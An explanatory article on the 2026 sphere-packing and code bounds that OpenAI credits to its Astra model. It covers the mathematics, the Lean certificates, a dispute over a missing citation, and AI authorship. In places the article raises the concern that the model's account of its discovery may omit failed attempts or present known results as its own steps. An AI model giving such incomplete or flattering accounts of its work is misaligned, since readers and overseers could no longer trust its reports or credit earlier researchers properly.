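| 0.10 | 0.5310 | 0.72193 | 0.69274 | 0.69256 | 1.14 |
| 0.15 | 0.3902 | 0.59186 | 0.57345 | 0.57279 | 1.6 |
| 0.20 | 0.2781 | 0.46900 | 0.46136 | 0.45968 | 3.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.1887 | 0.35458 | 0.35371 | 0.35038 | 10 |
| 0.30 | 0.1187 | 0.25022 | 0.25022 | 0.24838 | 3.6 |
| 0.40 | 0.0290 | 0.08147 | 0.08147 | 0.08134 | 1.1 |

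The gain is largest around δ = 0.25, where it closes about 2 per cent of the gap between the second MRRW bound and the Gilbert–Varshamov bound. At δ = 0.1 it closes about 0.1 per cent.

Nobody had found these functions before, partly because of their form. The classical ones are (t − s) times the square of a single polynomial, like Levenshtein's functions for the sphere. OpenAI's are (t − s) times a sum of d_E² squares, and Barg points out that no single square of a polynomial of degree L or less gives the same function. When Barg and Nogin looked for the best function in 2008, they optimised over single squares and got the MRRW polynomial again. A numerical study by Barg and Jaffe in 2001 had also suggested that MRRW was the best bound obtainable from Delsarte's program, because the possible improvement was too small to detect at the precision of the time.

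### The same bound from quantum channels

In the same month, Alrabiah and Guruswami improved both MRRW bounds at every δ, by a method that looks quite different. They imagined sending each bit of a codeword as one of two quantum states and decoding with a standard procedure called the pretty good measurement. If this gets each bit wrong with probability at most p, where p is less than δ, then on average at most pn of the n bits are wrong. But a wrong codeword differs from the right one in at least δn places, so the receiver decodes to a wrong codeword with probability at most p/δ. The receiver therefore decodes correctly with at least a fixed positive probability, so the code's rate cannot exceed the channel's capacity.

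Each channel with a low enough error rate gives a bound on codes, so the problem is to find the one with the smallest capacity. Pure quantum states reproduce the first MRRW bound, and mixed states, which add some ordinary randomness, improve on it.

Barg showed by a change of variables that the mixed-state bound equals OpenAI's bound for the whole cube. The two proofs also use the same a and b. Each codeword's mixed state is concentrated on a subspace of about 2^(H(b)n) dimensions, inside a common space of about 2^(H(a)n) dimensions. Gay and colleagues compared the improvements on the second MRRW bound and proved that OpenAI's combined bound is never weaker than the one from quantum channels.

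### Points on a sphere

For spherical codes, the levels consist of harmonic polynomials, which are the higher-dimensional counterparts of waves on a circle. The subspace attached to a point x consists of the degree-k harmonic polynomials in the directions perpendicular to x. When k = 1, these are the linear functions of those directions, which form a space of dimension d − 1.

The dimensions now grow according to

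S(a) = (1 + a) log₂(1 + a) − a log₂ a,

the same function as in the 1978 code term. The simplest version of OpenAI's bound has exponent S(a) − S(b), provided that

2(a − b)(1 + a + b)/((1 + 2a)√(a(1 + a))) ≥ cos θ.

At 60°, setting b = 0 requires a = 0.077 and gives the 1978 exponent, 0.4014. Raising b to about 0.0038 requires a = 0.086 and lowers the exponent to 0.3973.

OpenAI also added levels that do not consist of ordinary polynomials. Multiplying a harmonic polynomial by the position vector of a point, instead of by a single coordinate, produces parts in the two neighbouring degrees and a part in a different kind of space, made of tensors. Including these spaces turns the chain of levels into a grid. More complicated subspaces lead to grids with more dimensions, and OpenAI arranged the resulting bounds into an infinite hierarchy. Each step up the hierarchy strictly improves the bound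 for every cos θ between 0 and 1, even after Sidel'nikov's comparison of different angles has strengthened both bounds.

At 60°, the code size is the number of balls that can touch a central ball. For this case, level 2 of the hierarchy lowers the exponent in the upper bound from the previous best of 0.40094 to 0.39661, which reduces the leading term by a factor of about 20 in dimension 1,000.

### Back to sphere packing

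The inequality Δ_d ≤ sin^d(θ/2)·A(d + 1, θ) turns these results into packing bounds. At θ = 60°, sin(θ/2) is ½, so the packing exponent is 1 − 0.39661, or about 0.6034. This accounts for about four fifths of the increase from 0.5991 to 0.6044.

To get the rest, OpenAI used more and more levels and smaller and smaller angles. The construction takes its parameters from the roots and turning points of Chebyshev polynomials, a classical family whose values swing evenly between −1 and 1. As the number of levels grows, the result approaches a simple formula. For any u > 0, the angle satisfies

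cos θ = 1 − (2/π) arcsin(1/(1 + 2u)),

and the code term is ½S(u). Subtracting it from −log₂ sin(θ/2) gives the packing exponent.

| u | Angle θ | −log₂ sin(θ/2) | Code term | Packing exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48.2° | 1.29248 | 0.68872 | 0.60376 |
| 1 | 38.4° | 1.60429 | 1.00000 | 0.60429 |
| 2 | 29.3° | 1.98183 | 1.37744 | 0.60439 |
| 10 | 14.1° | 3.02163 | 2.41723 | 0.60440 |

The 1978 bound works best at 63°, but the new bounds keep improving as the angle shrinks. When u is large, 1 − cos θ is about 1/(πu) and S(u) is about log₂(eu), so the packing exponent tends to

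½ log₂(2πu) − ½ log₂(eu) = ½ log₂(2π/e) = 0.6044005…

The order of the limits matters, as it did for the altered Gaussian. The proof first lets the dimension grow with the level and the angle fixed, then raises the level and shrinks the angle.

No finite level reaches 0.6044. OpenAI expressed the shortfall as a relative entropy, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is positive at every level. The two proofs of the exponent are also related, because as the angle shrinks, the spherical construction produces the same function w* that moved the sign change inward in the altered Gaussian.

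### The honeycomb hierarchy

For binary codes, OpenAI used only chains of levels. Gay and colleagues extended these chains into grids later in August 2026, after OpenAI's release. The symmetries of the cube act on the spaces of parity functions and on many other spaces that contain copies of the same attached subspace. The first level of Gay and colleagues' hierarchy includes all such spaces in a certain class, and its bound has four adjustable parameters, while OpenAI's whole-cube bound has two.

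The larger family includes the whole-cube bound on its boundary and the second MRRW bound as a symmetric special case. Asymmetric choices between the two improve on OpenAI's combined bound for δ above about 0.175. The largest gain in the computed values is 0.0011, at δ = 0.225, where the bound falls from 0.40459 to 0.40346. The team used quantum channels to derive a further level, which lowers this to 0.40339 and also gains 0.0003 at δ = 0.175. At δ = 0.1, that level lowers OpenAI's value only from 0.692557 to 0.692551.

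After enough steps, a more elaborate form of the hierarchy gives the exact maximum size of a code of any fixed length. This does not determine R(δ), because the number of steps needed may grow with the length.

### An exact value at rate one half

On 30 September 2026, Salmon (2026), in *The half-rate linear programming bound for binary codes is 1/2 − 1/π*, found the exact limit of Delsarte's program at one relative distance. At

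δ = ½ − 1/π ≈ 0.1817,

the best bound the program can give on the rate is exactly ½. This is the first exact value for any δ between 0 and ½.

| Bound on the rate at δ = ½ − 1/π | Value |
|---|---|
| First MRRW | 0.51308 |
| Second MRRW | 0.50178 |
| OpenAI | 0.50055 |
| Gay and colleagues, first level | 0.50035 |
| Salmon | 0.5 |

The number 1/π appears for much the same reason as in sphere packing. The Krawtchouk transform is the analogue for strings of the Fourier transform on space. Salmon considered functions that depend only on the number of ones in a string, equal their own transform or its negative, are zero at the all-zeros string, and are nonnegative for every string with at least r ones. The smallest possible r is about (½ − 1/π)n for either sign. The proof of the lower bound on r adapts OpenAI's argument about where the mass of such a function can lie, using a half-disk instead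 of the strip.

In space, any auxiliary function can be rescaled to agree with its transform at the origin. Strings cannot be rescaled, but choosing rate ½ serves the same purpose. A self-dual code consists of exactly the strings that share an even number of ones with each of its codewords. It has rate ½, and the transform leaves its pattern of distances unchanged. At this rate, the solutions of Delsarte's program behave like the distance patterns of self-dual codes, so they lead to functions of the kind Salmon studied.

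To prove that the program reaches ½, Salmon had to use arbitrarily deep levels of the hierarchy from Gay and colleagues, just as the packing exponent needs every level of the spherical hierarchy. The result also implies that long codes that devote half their bits to data cannot have a relative distance that stays above 0.1817. The Gilbert–Varshamov bound guarantees that such codes exist with a relative distance of about 0.110.

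Better functions for Delsarte's program cannot close that gap. Samorodnitsky proved in 2001 that the program's bound is never below the average of the Gilbert–Varshamov and first MRRW values. At δ = 0.1, that average is 0.626 and the Gilbert–Varshamov rate is 0.531. At δ = ½ − 1/π, they are 0.415 and 0.316.

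## How did the model find the proof, and how was it checked?

According to OpenAI, an internal version of Astra found the arguments for all ten results. People then prepared the manuscripts with the same model. Finally, for each result, the model wrote a Lean certificate, which is a version of the proof that the program Lean can check step by step.

OpenAI's description of the last stage is not quite consistent. OpenAI first credits the model with the certificates, but later in the same announcement writes that "we helped prepare the manuscripts and formalize the proofs in Lean". So people had some part in the formalisation, but OpenAI doesn't explain how large it was. The company attributes the mathematics entirely to the model and argues that claiming human authorship would misrepresent how the proofs arose. OpenAI is the collection's only named author and takes responsibility for its correctness.

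### The $2,000 figure

OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000. Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and companies charge for them by the million. Astra had no public price yet, so OpenAI based the estimate on the price of Sol, a model it already sold.

OpenAI's wording ties the figure to the total number of tokens for "these problems". Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) also reports $2,000 as the total, an average of $200 per result. The programmer Simon Willison instead took the figure to mean less than $2,000 for each problem, which would allow a total of nearly $20,000. OpenAI gave no separate figure for sphere packing, which may have cost much more or much less than the $200 average.

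The estimate covers only the search for solutions, not the tokens used to write the manuscripts and the Lean certificates. It also excludes the cost of training Astra and the work of OpenAI's staff, as the IT company noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) points out.

The cost figure also leaves out failed attempts. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the company had tried other major problems without success, although it had not spent much on each. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this remark in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (2026) and argues that a fair price would include those attempts. OpenAI hasn't published the number of failed attempts. If it had tried a hundred problems at $200 each, for example, the ten successes would have cost $20,000 in tokens.

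### The model's account of the discovery

OpenAI published the proofs with *How the Ideas Came Together*, a 62-page account of how the model reached the ten results. A model reconstructed this account from the reasoning produced during the search. Willison notes that OpenAI published neither that reasoning nor the prompts. Outside readers therefore can't tell whether the account leaves out failed attempts or makes the route look more direct than it was.

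Stephen Miller, who helped solve the packing problem in dimension 24, read the opening pages of the account. Miller (2026), in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, reports that the Mellin transform is presented near the top of the second page as the first new idea, but disputes that it was new. Even so, the transform marks the change of approach that let the model alter the Gaussian itself, instead of only multiplying it by a polynomial. The account then gives a calculation of how far altering the Gaussian can move the sign change inward.

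The published proof also shows why simpler constructions fail. Low-degree polynomials leave the sign change too far out, the strongest alteration of the Gaussian destroys its decay, and a slightly weaker one can give the wrong sign further out. Each step of the final construction fixes a specific failure of the one before, so the model may well have found the steps in this order, but the proof doesn't show whether it did or how many other constructions it abandoned.

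The search had a known target, because Afkhami-Jeddi and colleagues had already conjectured that the radius should be √d/π. A construction could be judged by how close it came to that value, and the other half of the proof had to exclude every radius below it.

It is hard to tell how much the discovery depended on Astra in particular. Mowshowitz reports an experiment by the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who gave the ten problems to Anthropic's model Fable, with a generic prompt and no internet access. After 24 hours Fable had solved five, but not sphere packing or the bounds on codes. Alpöge already knew that all ten had solutions, while OpenAI had to find out which problems its model could solve. A day is also too short to show that Fable couldn't have found the packing proof. OpenAI published no comparable test of its own earlier models.

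### What Lean checks

Lean is a formal language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that each step of a proof follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. The kernel applies the same rules whether a person or a model wrote the proof, so nobody has to trust the model's reasoning.

A file can still pass without proving everything. Lean's command "sorry" stands in for a missing proof, and any theorem that relies on it is incomplete. An author can also declare a new axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. Another command, "native_decide", uses Lean's compiler for part of a calculation, so readers must trust a much larger program than the kernel.

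OpenAI put its certificates in a public repository called ten-proofs. According to noze, the ten main files contain no "sorry", no new axioms and no use of "native_decide". The repository lists only Lean's three standard axioms:

- two statements that imply each other count as equal
- it is possible to choose an element from any nonempty collection
- when we group objects by a relation, related objects count as the same

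Most mathematicians use all of these principles without comment, so the proofs rest on no unusual assumptions.

Quartz (2026) reports that the repository contains no uses of "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. This is true of the main files, but noze found the command in a separate folder. The files there state the theorems and use "sorry" in place of the proofs, so that a tool called Comparator can check the finished proofs against those statements. The blogger gasstationmanager (2026), in *Updates*, recommends keeping the statements separate and warns newcomers not to trust an AI-written proof just because Lean accepts the file.

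The repository also records a run time of one week and names Codex, OpenAI's system for programming with AI agents. Because these entries describe the formalisation, the week was probably spent writing the certificates, not finding the arguments. noze gives no separate time for sphere packing.

### What a reader still has to check

Lean can prove that a formal statement is true, but a reader has to decide whether it is the intended theorem. The repository lists the names and locations of twelve main results, so a reader can compare those twelve statements with the paper instead of checking all 249 pages.

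For Theorem 1.1, the formal version has to define auxiliary functions and LP_d as the paper does, and then state the limit of LP_d^(1/d). If someone left out the condition f̂(0) > 0, for instance, the zero function would qualify as an auxiliary function. Its ratio f(0)/f̂(0) would be 0/0, which equals 0 in Lean's standard library because division by zero is defined to give zero. LP_d would then be 0 in every dimension. The mistake would be noticed because the limit would be 0 instead of 0.6577, so the theorem would be false and could not be proved. Such mistakes are therefore easier to notice when the theorem states an exact limit than when it states a one-sided bound.

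Theorem 1.1 doesn't mention balls, so the conclusion about packings also needs a formal definition of Δ_d and a proof that Δ_d ≤ LP_d. Lean wouldn't catch a faulty definition that made Δ_d equal to 0, because the inequality would then be trivially true. It also helps to check the theorem's statement for extra conditions, because Lean treats them as part of the theorem and doesn't include them in its list of axioms.

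People had already done some of this work for sphere packing. OpenAI's repository credits two earlier Lean projects. By then, mathematicians and AI tools had formalised Viazovska's proof, which uses the Cohn–Elkies bound. Hariharan and colleagues explain that in the project for dimension 8, people wrote the key definitions and theorem statements before an AI model called Gauss helped complete the proof. If OpenAI's certificate uses the same definition of packing density, readers can rely on that earlier work. The repository lists OpenAI's own formalisation as "agent-reviewed", which suggests that AI agents compared the statements with the paper.

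In May 2026, OpenAI's previous major result came from a model that disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Outside mathematicians checked that proof at OpenAI's request and wrote a companion paper explaining it. According to noze, the paper was 19 pages long and had nine authors, including Noga Alon and Tim Gowers. The August announcement names no such group for sphere packing. The certificate gives stronger assurance than human review that every step is valid, but a companion paper can explain why the argument works and which parts are new.

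### What specialists made of it

Miller wrote on 3 August, two days after the announcement, that he was "deeply impressed" by the improvement on the Kabatiansky–Levenshtein bound and considered it evidence of the model's reasoning power. But he had stopped reading on the second page of the account because of a dispute over citations, so his praise concerns the importance of the result and is not a check of the proof.

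Other mathematicians have reused the arguments. Edwin applied the strip argument to a different inequality, and Salmon adapted the packing chapter's lower-bound argument to binary codes, where parts of it became easier. For the upper bound, Salmon generalised the moving subspaces from OpenAI's chapter on codes instead of the altered Gaussian. Adapting a proof requires understanding why each step works, so these papers are good evidence that specialists can follow the lower-bound half of the packing proof as well as verify it by computer.

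Vanoni and colleagues took the theorem's exponent, 0.6044, as the exact limit of the linear program and compared their own constructions with it. Their best explicit pattern of distances between centres has an exponent of 0.6226, so its density is still exponentially below the new upper bound. Their use of the theorem shows that specialists in packing accept the result, but it does not test the proof.

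For the companion result on codes, Barg rewrote part of the proof for other coding theorists. The improvement for spherical codes uses similar ideas, so his explanation also helps readers understand OpenAI's second route to the packing exponent.

The packing proof is fairly short. The argument that no auxiliary function can beat the limit takes about five pages, and the construction of functions that reach it takes about fourteen. Both rely mainly on classical tools, such as the gamma function, Mellin transforms and harmonic functions on a strip. The hard part was finding a combination of them that gives the exact constant from both sides.

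Henry Yuen had spent years on quantum parallel repetition, another of the ten problems. He expected the model's proof to be right, though he found its account of the proof "interesting but opaque". He complained that the paper explained routine steps at length and then introduced its central idea as if it were obvious. The Lean proof did not help him understand why the approach worked. The sphere-packing chapter is better in one respect, since its introduction outlines both halves of the argument. Miller called the accompanying account "scientifically crucial" because the ideas behind a breakthrough often matter more to mathematicians than the solved problem.

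Mathematicians have also begun to use Astra for their own work on packing. For the October paper on lattice packings, Zubrilina used the released model GPT-6 Astra to explore a modified Cohn–Elkies linear program numerically.

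## Which ideas came from earlier work, and was credit given?

OpenAI's paper credits most of the earlier ideas behind its sphere-packing proof. The main omission is a 2016 paper by Henry Cohn and Stephen Miller, who had already applied the Mellin transform to the functions of the Cohn–Elkies method. Miller complained publicly, and Scientific American reported the complaint under a headline about research misconduct. However, the 2016 paper contains much less of OpenAI's proof than that coverage suggests.

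### Miller's complaint

In his letter of 3 August 2026, Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, praised the result but objected to the first two pages of *How the Ideas Came Together*. He thought the first page should have mentioned the work of Cohn and his collaborators earlier, so that readers could tell which ideas were theirs. He objected to the second page because, he wrote, the Mellin transform had "already appeared prominently" in section 5 of his own paper with Cohn, which OpenAI did not cite.

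Miller believes that OpenAI trained its models on the paper, and he could see no other explanation for the similarity. He suggested that the citation may be missing because OpenAI was careless, or because its model had absorbed the literature so thoroughly that it could no longer find the right sources. He preferred to believe the second explanation, but pointed out that a Google search for "Cohn Elkies Mellin Transform" had returned his paper first, though OpenAI's own post ranked above it an hour later.

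The announcement gave no contact address, so Miller tried other ways of reaching the company. On 16 August he added that he had still received no response.

### The formula in both papers

In section 5, Cohn and Miller write M_f(s) for the Mellin transform of f, the integral of f(r) r^(s−1) over all positive r. They use the identity

M_f̂(s) = π^(d/2−s) · (Γ(s/2)/Γ((d−s)/2)) · M_f(d−s).

The same identity appears in the preliminaries of OpenAI's proof, with different letters. The functional equation behind the altered Gaussian follows from this identity by setting s = d/2 − it.

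Neither team discovered this identity. Cohn and Miller describe it as a short calculation and refer to a textbook by Lieb and Loss. OpenAI cites a 1971 textbook by Stein and Weiss and an online handbook of mathematical functions. The notes cite the same two references at the passage Miller objected to, so they don't present the identity as new. But they don't mention that anyone had applied it to sphere packing before.

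The papers have two other things in common. Both extend M_f to values of s where the integral no longer converges. The extended function is infinite at certain points, and its behaviour there reveals how f begins near the origin. In dimension 8, for example, Cohn and Miller's formula gives the coefficient of r² in f as

−(π⁶/12) · M_f̂(10).

Their conjectured coefficient of −27/10 implies that M_f̂(10) is 162/(5π⁶), or about 0.0337. OpenAI used the same kind of expansion to prove that its function f₊ is positive near the origin.

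The other shared observation is that the factor in the identity equals 1 at the midpoint, s = d/2, so f and f̂ have the same value of M there. Cohn and Miller pointed this out in dimension 8. It follows that M_g(d/2) = 0 for any function g that equals minus its own transform. OpenAI needed this fact to prove that the sign-uncertainty radius is smaller in the plus case than in the minus case, and gave a separate proof that covers less well-behaved functions.

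Anyone who applies the Mellin transform to these functions is likely to notice both facts quickly, so the overlap is weak evidence that the model took them from the 2016 paper, although that paper may well have been in its training data.

### What only the later proof contains

Cohn and Miller calculated M_f at a few points because they hoped to find exact formulas for the special functions. In dimension 8, they conjectured that M_f(4) is exactly 1/15. They could not identify the corresponding number in dimension 24, which is 0.177860964…. Section 5 does not prove a new packing bound or cover what happens as the dimension grows.

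The 2016 paper does not contain OpenAI's two main arguments, and Miller does not claim that it does. One is the strip estimate, which rules out better auxiliary functions, and the other is the signed density that alters the Gaussian. Both use the identity, but the identity alone gives no bound on packings. Someone who started from section 5 would still have had to find both arguments and the calculations that produce π in each.

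He is right that it used the Mellin transform on Cohn–Elkies functions earlier. A specialist would normally cite it for that, even when taking the formula from a textbook. The omission leaves the history of the proof incomplete but doesn't affect its validity, which is all that Lean checks.

### Credit in the paper and in the notes

The sphere-packing chapter is more careful in crediting the other ideas it builds on. It credits Gorbachev, Cohn and Elkies for the linear program, and Cohn and Gonçalves for connecting packing with functions that equal the negative of their own Fourier transform. It also states that the main theorem proves a rate that Afkhami-Jeddi, Cohn and their colleagues conjectured in 2020. Cohn is an author of eight of the chapter's 24 references, and Miller of two.

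One of those two is *The sphere packing problem in dimension 24* (2016), in which Cohn, Miller and three colleagues proved that the Leech lattice is optimal. Its fourth reference is the Cohn and Miller paper that OpenAI left out, so OpenAI could have found that paper by following the references of one it did cite.

The notes give less credit than the chapter does. They cite the 2020 paper in a group of three references but don't mention that it had predicted the radius √d/π. Someone who read only the notes could easily think that the model had discovered this value as well as proved it. This supports Miller's complaint about the first page.

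The notes also contain an "extended first approach" to the lower bound that uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and reaches the same radius as Edwin's 2025 proof. Edwin's paper is cited in the chapter but not in the notes. The model may have derived the bound independently, but in the notes the bound appears as a step in the model's own search, with no sign that it was already known. Miller did not raise this example, though it fits his broader concern at least as well as the Mellin transform does.

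### The misconduct charge and OpenAI's reply

Scientific American reported the dispute within a week of OpenAI's announcement. Miller told the magazine that OpenAI was deliberately "running roughshod" over earlier work and that the pattern pointed to research misconduct. This charge was more serious than the one in his letter, where he had hoped that the model was simply unable to find the right citations.

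According to the article, the packing proof depends on an argument that first appeared in the 2016 paper. This is misleading because the identity is older than 2016 and the arguments that determine the new exponent are not in that paper. A missing reference also doesn't show that anyone left it out deliberately.

The other case in the article is OpenAI's construction of a non-sofic group, a group that permutations of finite sets cannot approximate arbitrarily well. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, found that the key step combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute those ideas in the paper, but he blamed the company for ignoring them in its publicity. The headline attributes the charge of misconduct to "experts", but Miller is the only person in the article who makes it.

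Fournier-Facio criticized OpenAI's original announcement for saying that the ten problems had seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade". This was true of the sphere-packing exponent, which nobody had improved since 1978. But Sardari, Zargar and others had lowered the bound by constant factors, and the 2020 paper had predicted the new exponent to four decimal places. Edwin had also improved the lower bound on the sign-uncertainty radii a year earlier.

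OpenAI had changed the sentence by the time the article appeared. The revised announcement claims only that each result solves a "long-standing open problem" or makes substantial progress on one.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Scientific American that the company took responsibility for the correctness of the results and was "meeting the same standards generally expected of human mathematicians". The company planned small updates to the paper that week. The published reply did not mention the Mellin transform or specify which references would change. The 1 August version does not cite Cohn and Miller, and it is unclear whether a later one does.

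OpenAI had faced a similar complaint in May, after its model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. The mathematician Wood, quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, recognised very similar ideas in the literature that the proof had not credited. In her view, this would be professional malpractice by a human who knew of those results. It is hard to judge whether a model knew of them, because nobody outside OpenAI can easily establish what the model learned from a particular paper.

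### Who should be the author?

In August, OpenAI refused to claim human authorship for a proof "generated entirely by an AI system", which implies that an author line should record who or what found the proof.

Two months earlier, a group of mathematicians and other scholars had taken a different position in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026). They argued that credit and responsibility belong to humans and that mathematicians should not give them to automated systems, since AI can obscure the human labour behind a result but does not replace it. The declaration grew out of a conference in the Netherlands in September 2025, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it.

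The declaration also makes human authors responsible for complete and accurate citations. Because AI tools are known to be poor at attributing ideas, it asks mathematicians to search actively for the sources that made a result possible, and to state in the publication when they cannot attribute an idea properly. It asks collaborations between mathematicians and companies to meet the same standards.

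OpenAI expressed "deep respect" for the declaration's signers and was open about the model's role. It accepted responsibility for correctness but did not mention citations, and the paper names no one responsible for them. Miller's difficulty in finding anyone to contact shows why a named person is needed. OpenAI could name the people who prepared the manuscript and make them responsible for its references, without claiming that they found the proof. This would meet the declaration's demand for accountability, though the two sides would still disagree about who deserves credit.

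Rodrigo Ochigame, a member of the declaration's working group, had already criticised the unit-distance proof for "inadequate attribution of related ideas", as quoted in the newsletter siliconreckoner. Better citation may not fully solve the problem, because mathematicians normally cite only the results a proof uses directly, not the earlier work behind them, as the blogger profbachman points out in *The Leiden Declaration*. As AI-written proofs build on one another, human contributions will disappear from the reference lists even if every proof follows the usual rules.

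That custom only partly excuses OpenAI in Miller's case. The proof uses the identity directly. OpenAI cited a textbook for it, so readers can check the step, but they can't learn from the citation who first used the identity on this problem.

In September 2026, 25 Fields medallists raised a broader objection in a declaration titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) reports their warning that competition between AI companies could damage mathematics. The signers included Maryna Viazovska, who solved the packing problem in dimension 8, and Terence Tao. The declaration accepts that AI can solve major problems but argues that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

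OpenAI published the bound during another dispute over credit. On 8 September, it had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working privately on related questions for about a year, with the help of several AI models. The Pioneer reports that OpenAI began its own attempt after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. It also reports that Buckmaster and OpenAI disagree about what they said to each other in private.

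The medallists' objection would apply to the sphere-packing proof even if its references were complete and everyone agreed on its author. They care less about the new exponent than about what mathematicians can learn from how it was proved. References help with this by showing readers where an idea has worked before and what else it can do. For instance, Cohn and Miller use the Mellin transform in Section 5 to look for exact formulas in dimensions 8 and 24, which is not a goal of OpenAI's proof.

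## How far is the new ceiling from the densest packings known?

The upper bound on packing density in dimension d now shrinks roughly as 2^(−0.6044d), but the best lower bound still shrinks roughly as 2^(−d), because every improvement to the lower bound so far has only multiplied 2^(−d) by a factor such as d or d².

### Empty ellipsoids in random lattices

The doubled-radius argument proves that some packing has density at least 2^(−d), but that packing need not be a lattice. Minkowski stated in 1893 that lattices reach this density too, and Hlawka proved it in 1943. Aubrun gives a short proof that chooses a lattice at random, with one point per v_d units of volume. The ball of radius 1 around the origin then contains one nonzero lattice point on average, by a formula of Siegel's. Nonzero lattice points come in pairs, x and −x, so the number in the ball is always even, and an average of 1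 means that at least half of the lattices have none there. In those lattices the centres are at least 1 apart, and balls of radius 1/2 cover a fraction 2^(−d) of space.

Rogers gained a factor proportional to d in 1947 by looking for an empty ellipsoid instead of an empty ball. A linear map can turn an ellipsoid into a ball, and it turns the lattice into another lattice. So if an ellipsoid centred at the origin contains no other lattice point, there is a lattice packing with density

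2^(−d) · (volume of the ellipsoid)/(volume per lattice point).

In Aubrun's version of the proof, the random lattice has d times as many points as before, so the volume per point is v_d/d. The sum of log(1/|x|) over all nonzero lattice points in the unit ball then averages exactly 1, so some lattice has a sum of at most 1.

In that lattice, take the shortest nonzero vector, then the shortest one in a new direction, and so on until there are d vectors. Because the total is at most 1, the product of their lengths is at least 1/e. An ellipsoid with half-axes of these lengths, suitably oriented, contains no nonzero lattice point. Its volume is at least v_d/e, so the packing has density at least (d/e) · 2^(−d).

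### More symmetry, or no lattice at all

Minkowski's argument works because lattice points come in pairs. In 2013 Venkatesh used lattices whose points come in larger groups. If a rotation maps the lattice to itself and returns every nonzero point to its starting place only after m steps, then these points come in groups of m, all at the same distance from the origin. The unit ball can therefore contain almost m nonzero points on average, and some lattice will still have none in it. This gives a density of nearly m · 2^(−d).

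Venkatesh's construction works in dimension d = 2φ(m), where φ(m) counts the whole numbers up to m that have no common factor with m. Choosing m to be the product of the first few primes makes it large compared with φ(m). For example, m = 2 · 3 · 5 · 7 = 210 gives φ(m) = 48 and d = 96. These choices give an infinite but very sparse sequence of dimensions, along which m grows in proportion to d log log d.

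In 2023, Campos, Jenssen, Michelen and Sahasrabudhe proved that sphere packings can reach a density of (½ − o(1)) d log d · 2^(−d), and their bound isn't limited to special dimensions. They used graphs instead of lattices. They scattered points at random, linked any two that were too close, and looked for a large set of points with no links between them.

### An ellipsoid that grows at random

Klartag raised the factor to d² in 2025. He also looked for an empty ellipsoid in a random lattice, but found it by a random process.

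An ellipse centred at the origin is determined by three numbers, the lengths of its two axes and its tilt. An ellipsoid centred at the origin in d dimensions takes d(d + 1)/2 numbers, which is 500,500 when d = 1,000. Klartag started with a ball that contained no nonzero lattice point and let these numbers change at random. Whenever the surface hit a lattice point, he restricted later changes to keep that point on the surface. Each contact removes one degree of freedom, so the ellipsoid can collect about d² contacts before it stops moving. *Stochastically evolving ellipsoids with symmetries* (Abuya, Gargava and Zhao, 2026) explains why this suggests a volume of order d². If the lattice has one point per unit of volume, each new unit of volume that the ellipsoid covers should contain about one new point.

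The ellipsoid both expands and contracts along the way, so the proof has to show that it grows overall. The ellipsoid is the set of points x with x·Ax < 1, where A is a symmetric matrix, and its volume is v_d/√(det A). The random changes don't affect the average of A, but they lower the average of log det A. Similarly, if the number 1 changes to 0.9 or 1.1 with equal probability, its average is still 1, but the average of its logarithm becomes slightly negative.

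Rezvyakova (2026), in *On the constant in Klartag's theorem for lattice packings in high dimensions*, calculated the size of this effect. Without contacts, log det A falls by about d²T/4 on average by time T. At T = 16 (log d)/d², the fall is 4 log d, which multiplies the volume by d². The contacts and a slightly smaller starting ball take back only a constant factor, so the final density is at least

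(1/(2e) − o(1)) d² · 2^(−d).

### The 2026 improvements

Abuya and colleagues combined Klartag's process with Venkatesh's symmetries. An ellipsoid with the same symmetry as the lattice reaches all m points of a group at once, and keeping them on its surface uses up only one degree of freedom. But the symmetry also leaves the ellipsoid fewer ways to move. To compensate, they replaced Venkatesh's dimension 2φ(m) with rφ(m), where r grows slowly with m. This gives a density proportional to d² log log d · 2^(−d), again in a sparse sequence of dimensions. With their choice of r, m = 210 corresponds to dimension 10,800, and the next product of primes, 2,310, to dimension 697,440.

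An AI model found much of this proof. Abuya and Gargava had already tried to combine the two methods with r = 2, but their bound seemed weaker than Klartag's. Zhao independently asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro to extend Venkatesh's construction. The model proposed the same combination, suggested letting r grow, and proved the bound. The three mathematicians then checked the proof and published the full conversation with the paper.

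*A cyclotomic gluing construction for lattice sphere packings* (Gargava, Gröbner and Simkin, 2026) extended the result to every sufficiently large dimension. The construction combines several symmetric components to reach dimensions that a single component misses. Placing two lattices side by side doesn't work, because the combined lattice has too many short vectors that are zero in one of the two parts.

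Their toy example shows how to remove those vectors. Let u and v be lists of r whole numbers, and keep the pair (u, v) only if u and v differ by a multiple of 3 in every position. If v is zero, every entry of u must now be a multiple of 3, so u is much longer. With r = 100, vectors that are zero in one part originally outnumber the others by a factor of roughly 2^50. After this change and a rescaling, the factor is roughly (2/3)^50, or about one in 600 million. (Both figures leave out factors that matter less as r grows.)

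The table lists each bound as a factor times 2^(−d). It also gives that factor's size at d = 1,000, ignoring o(1) terms, unless the bound contains an unspecified constant c.

| Lower bound | Factor | Size at d = 1,000 | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minkowski and Hlawka | 1 | 1 | all |
| Rogers, 1947 | d/e | 368 | all |
| Venkatesh, 2013 | c d log log d | | a sparse sequence |
| Campos and colleagues, 2023 | ½ d log d | 3,450 | all large |
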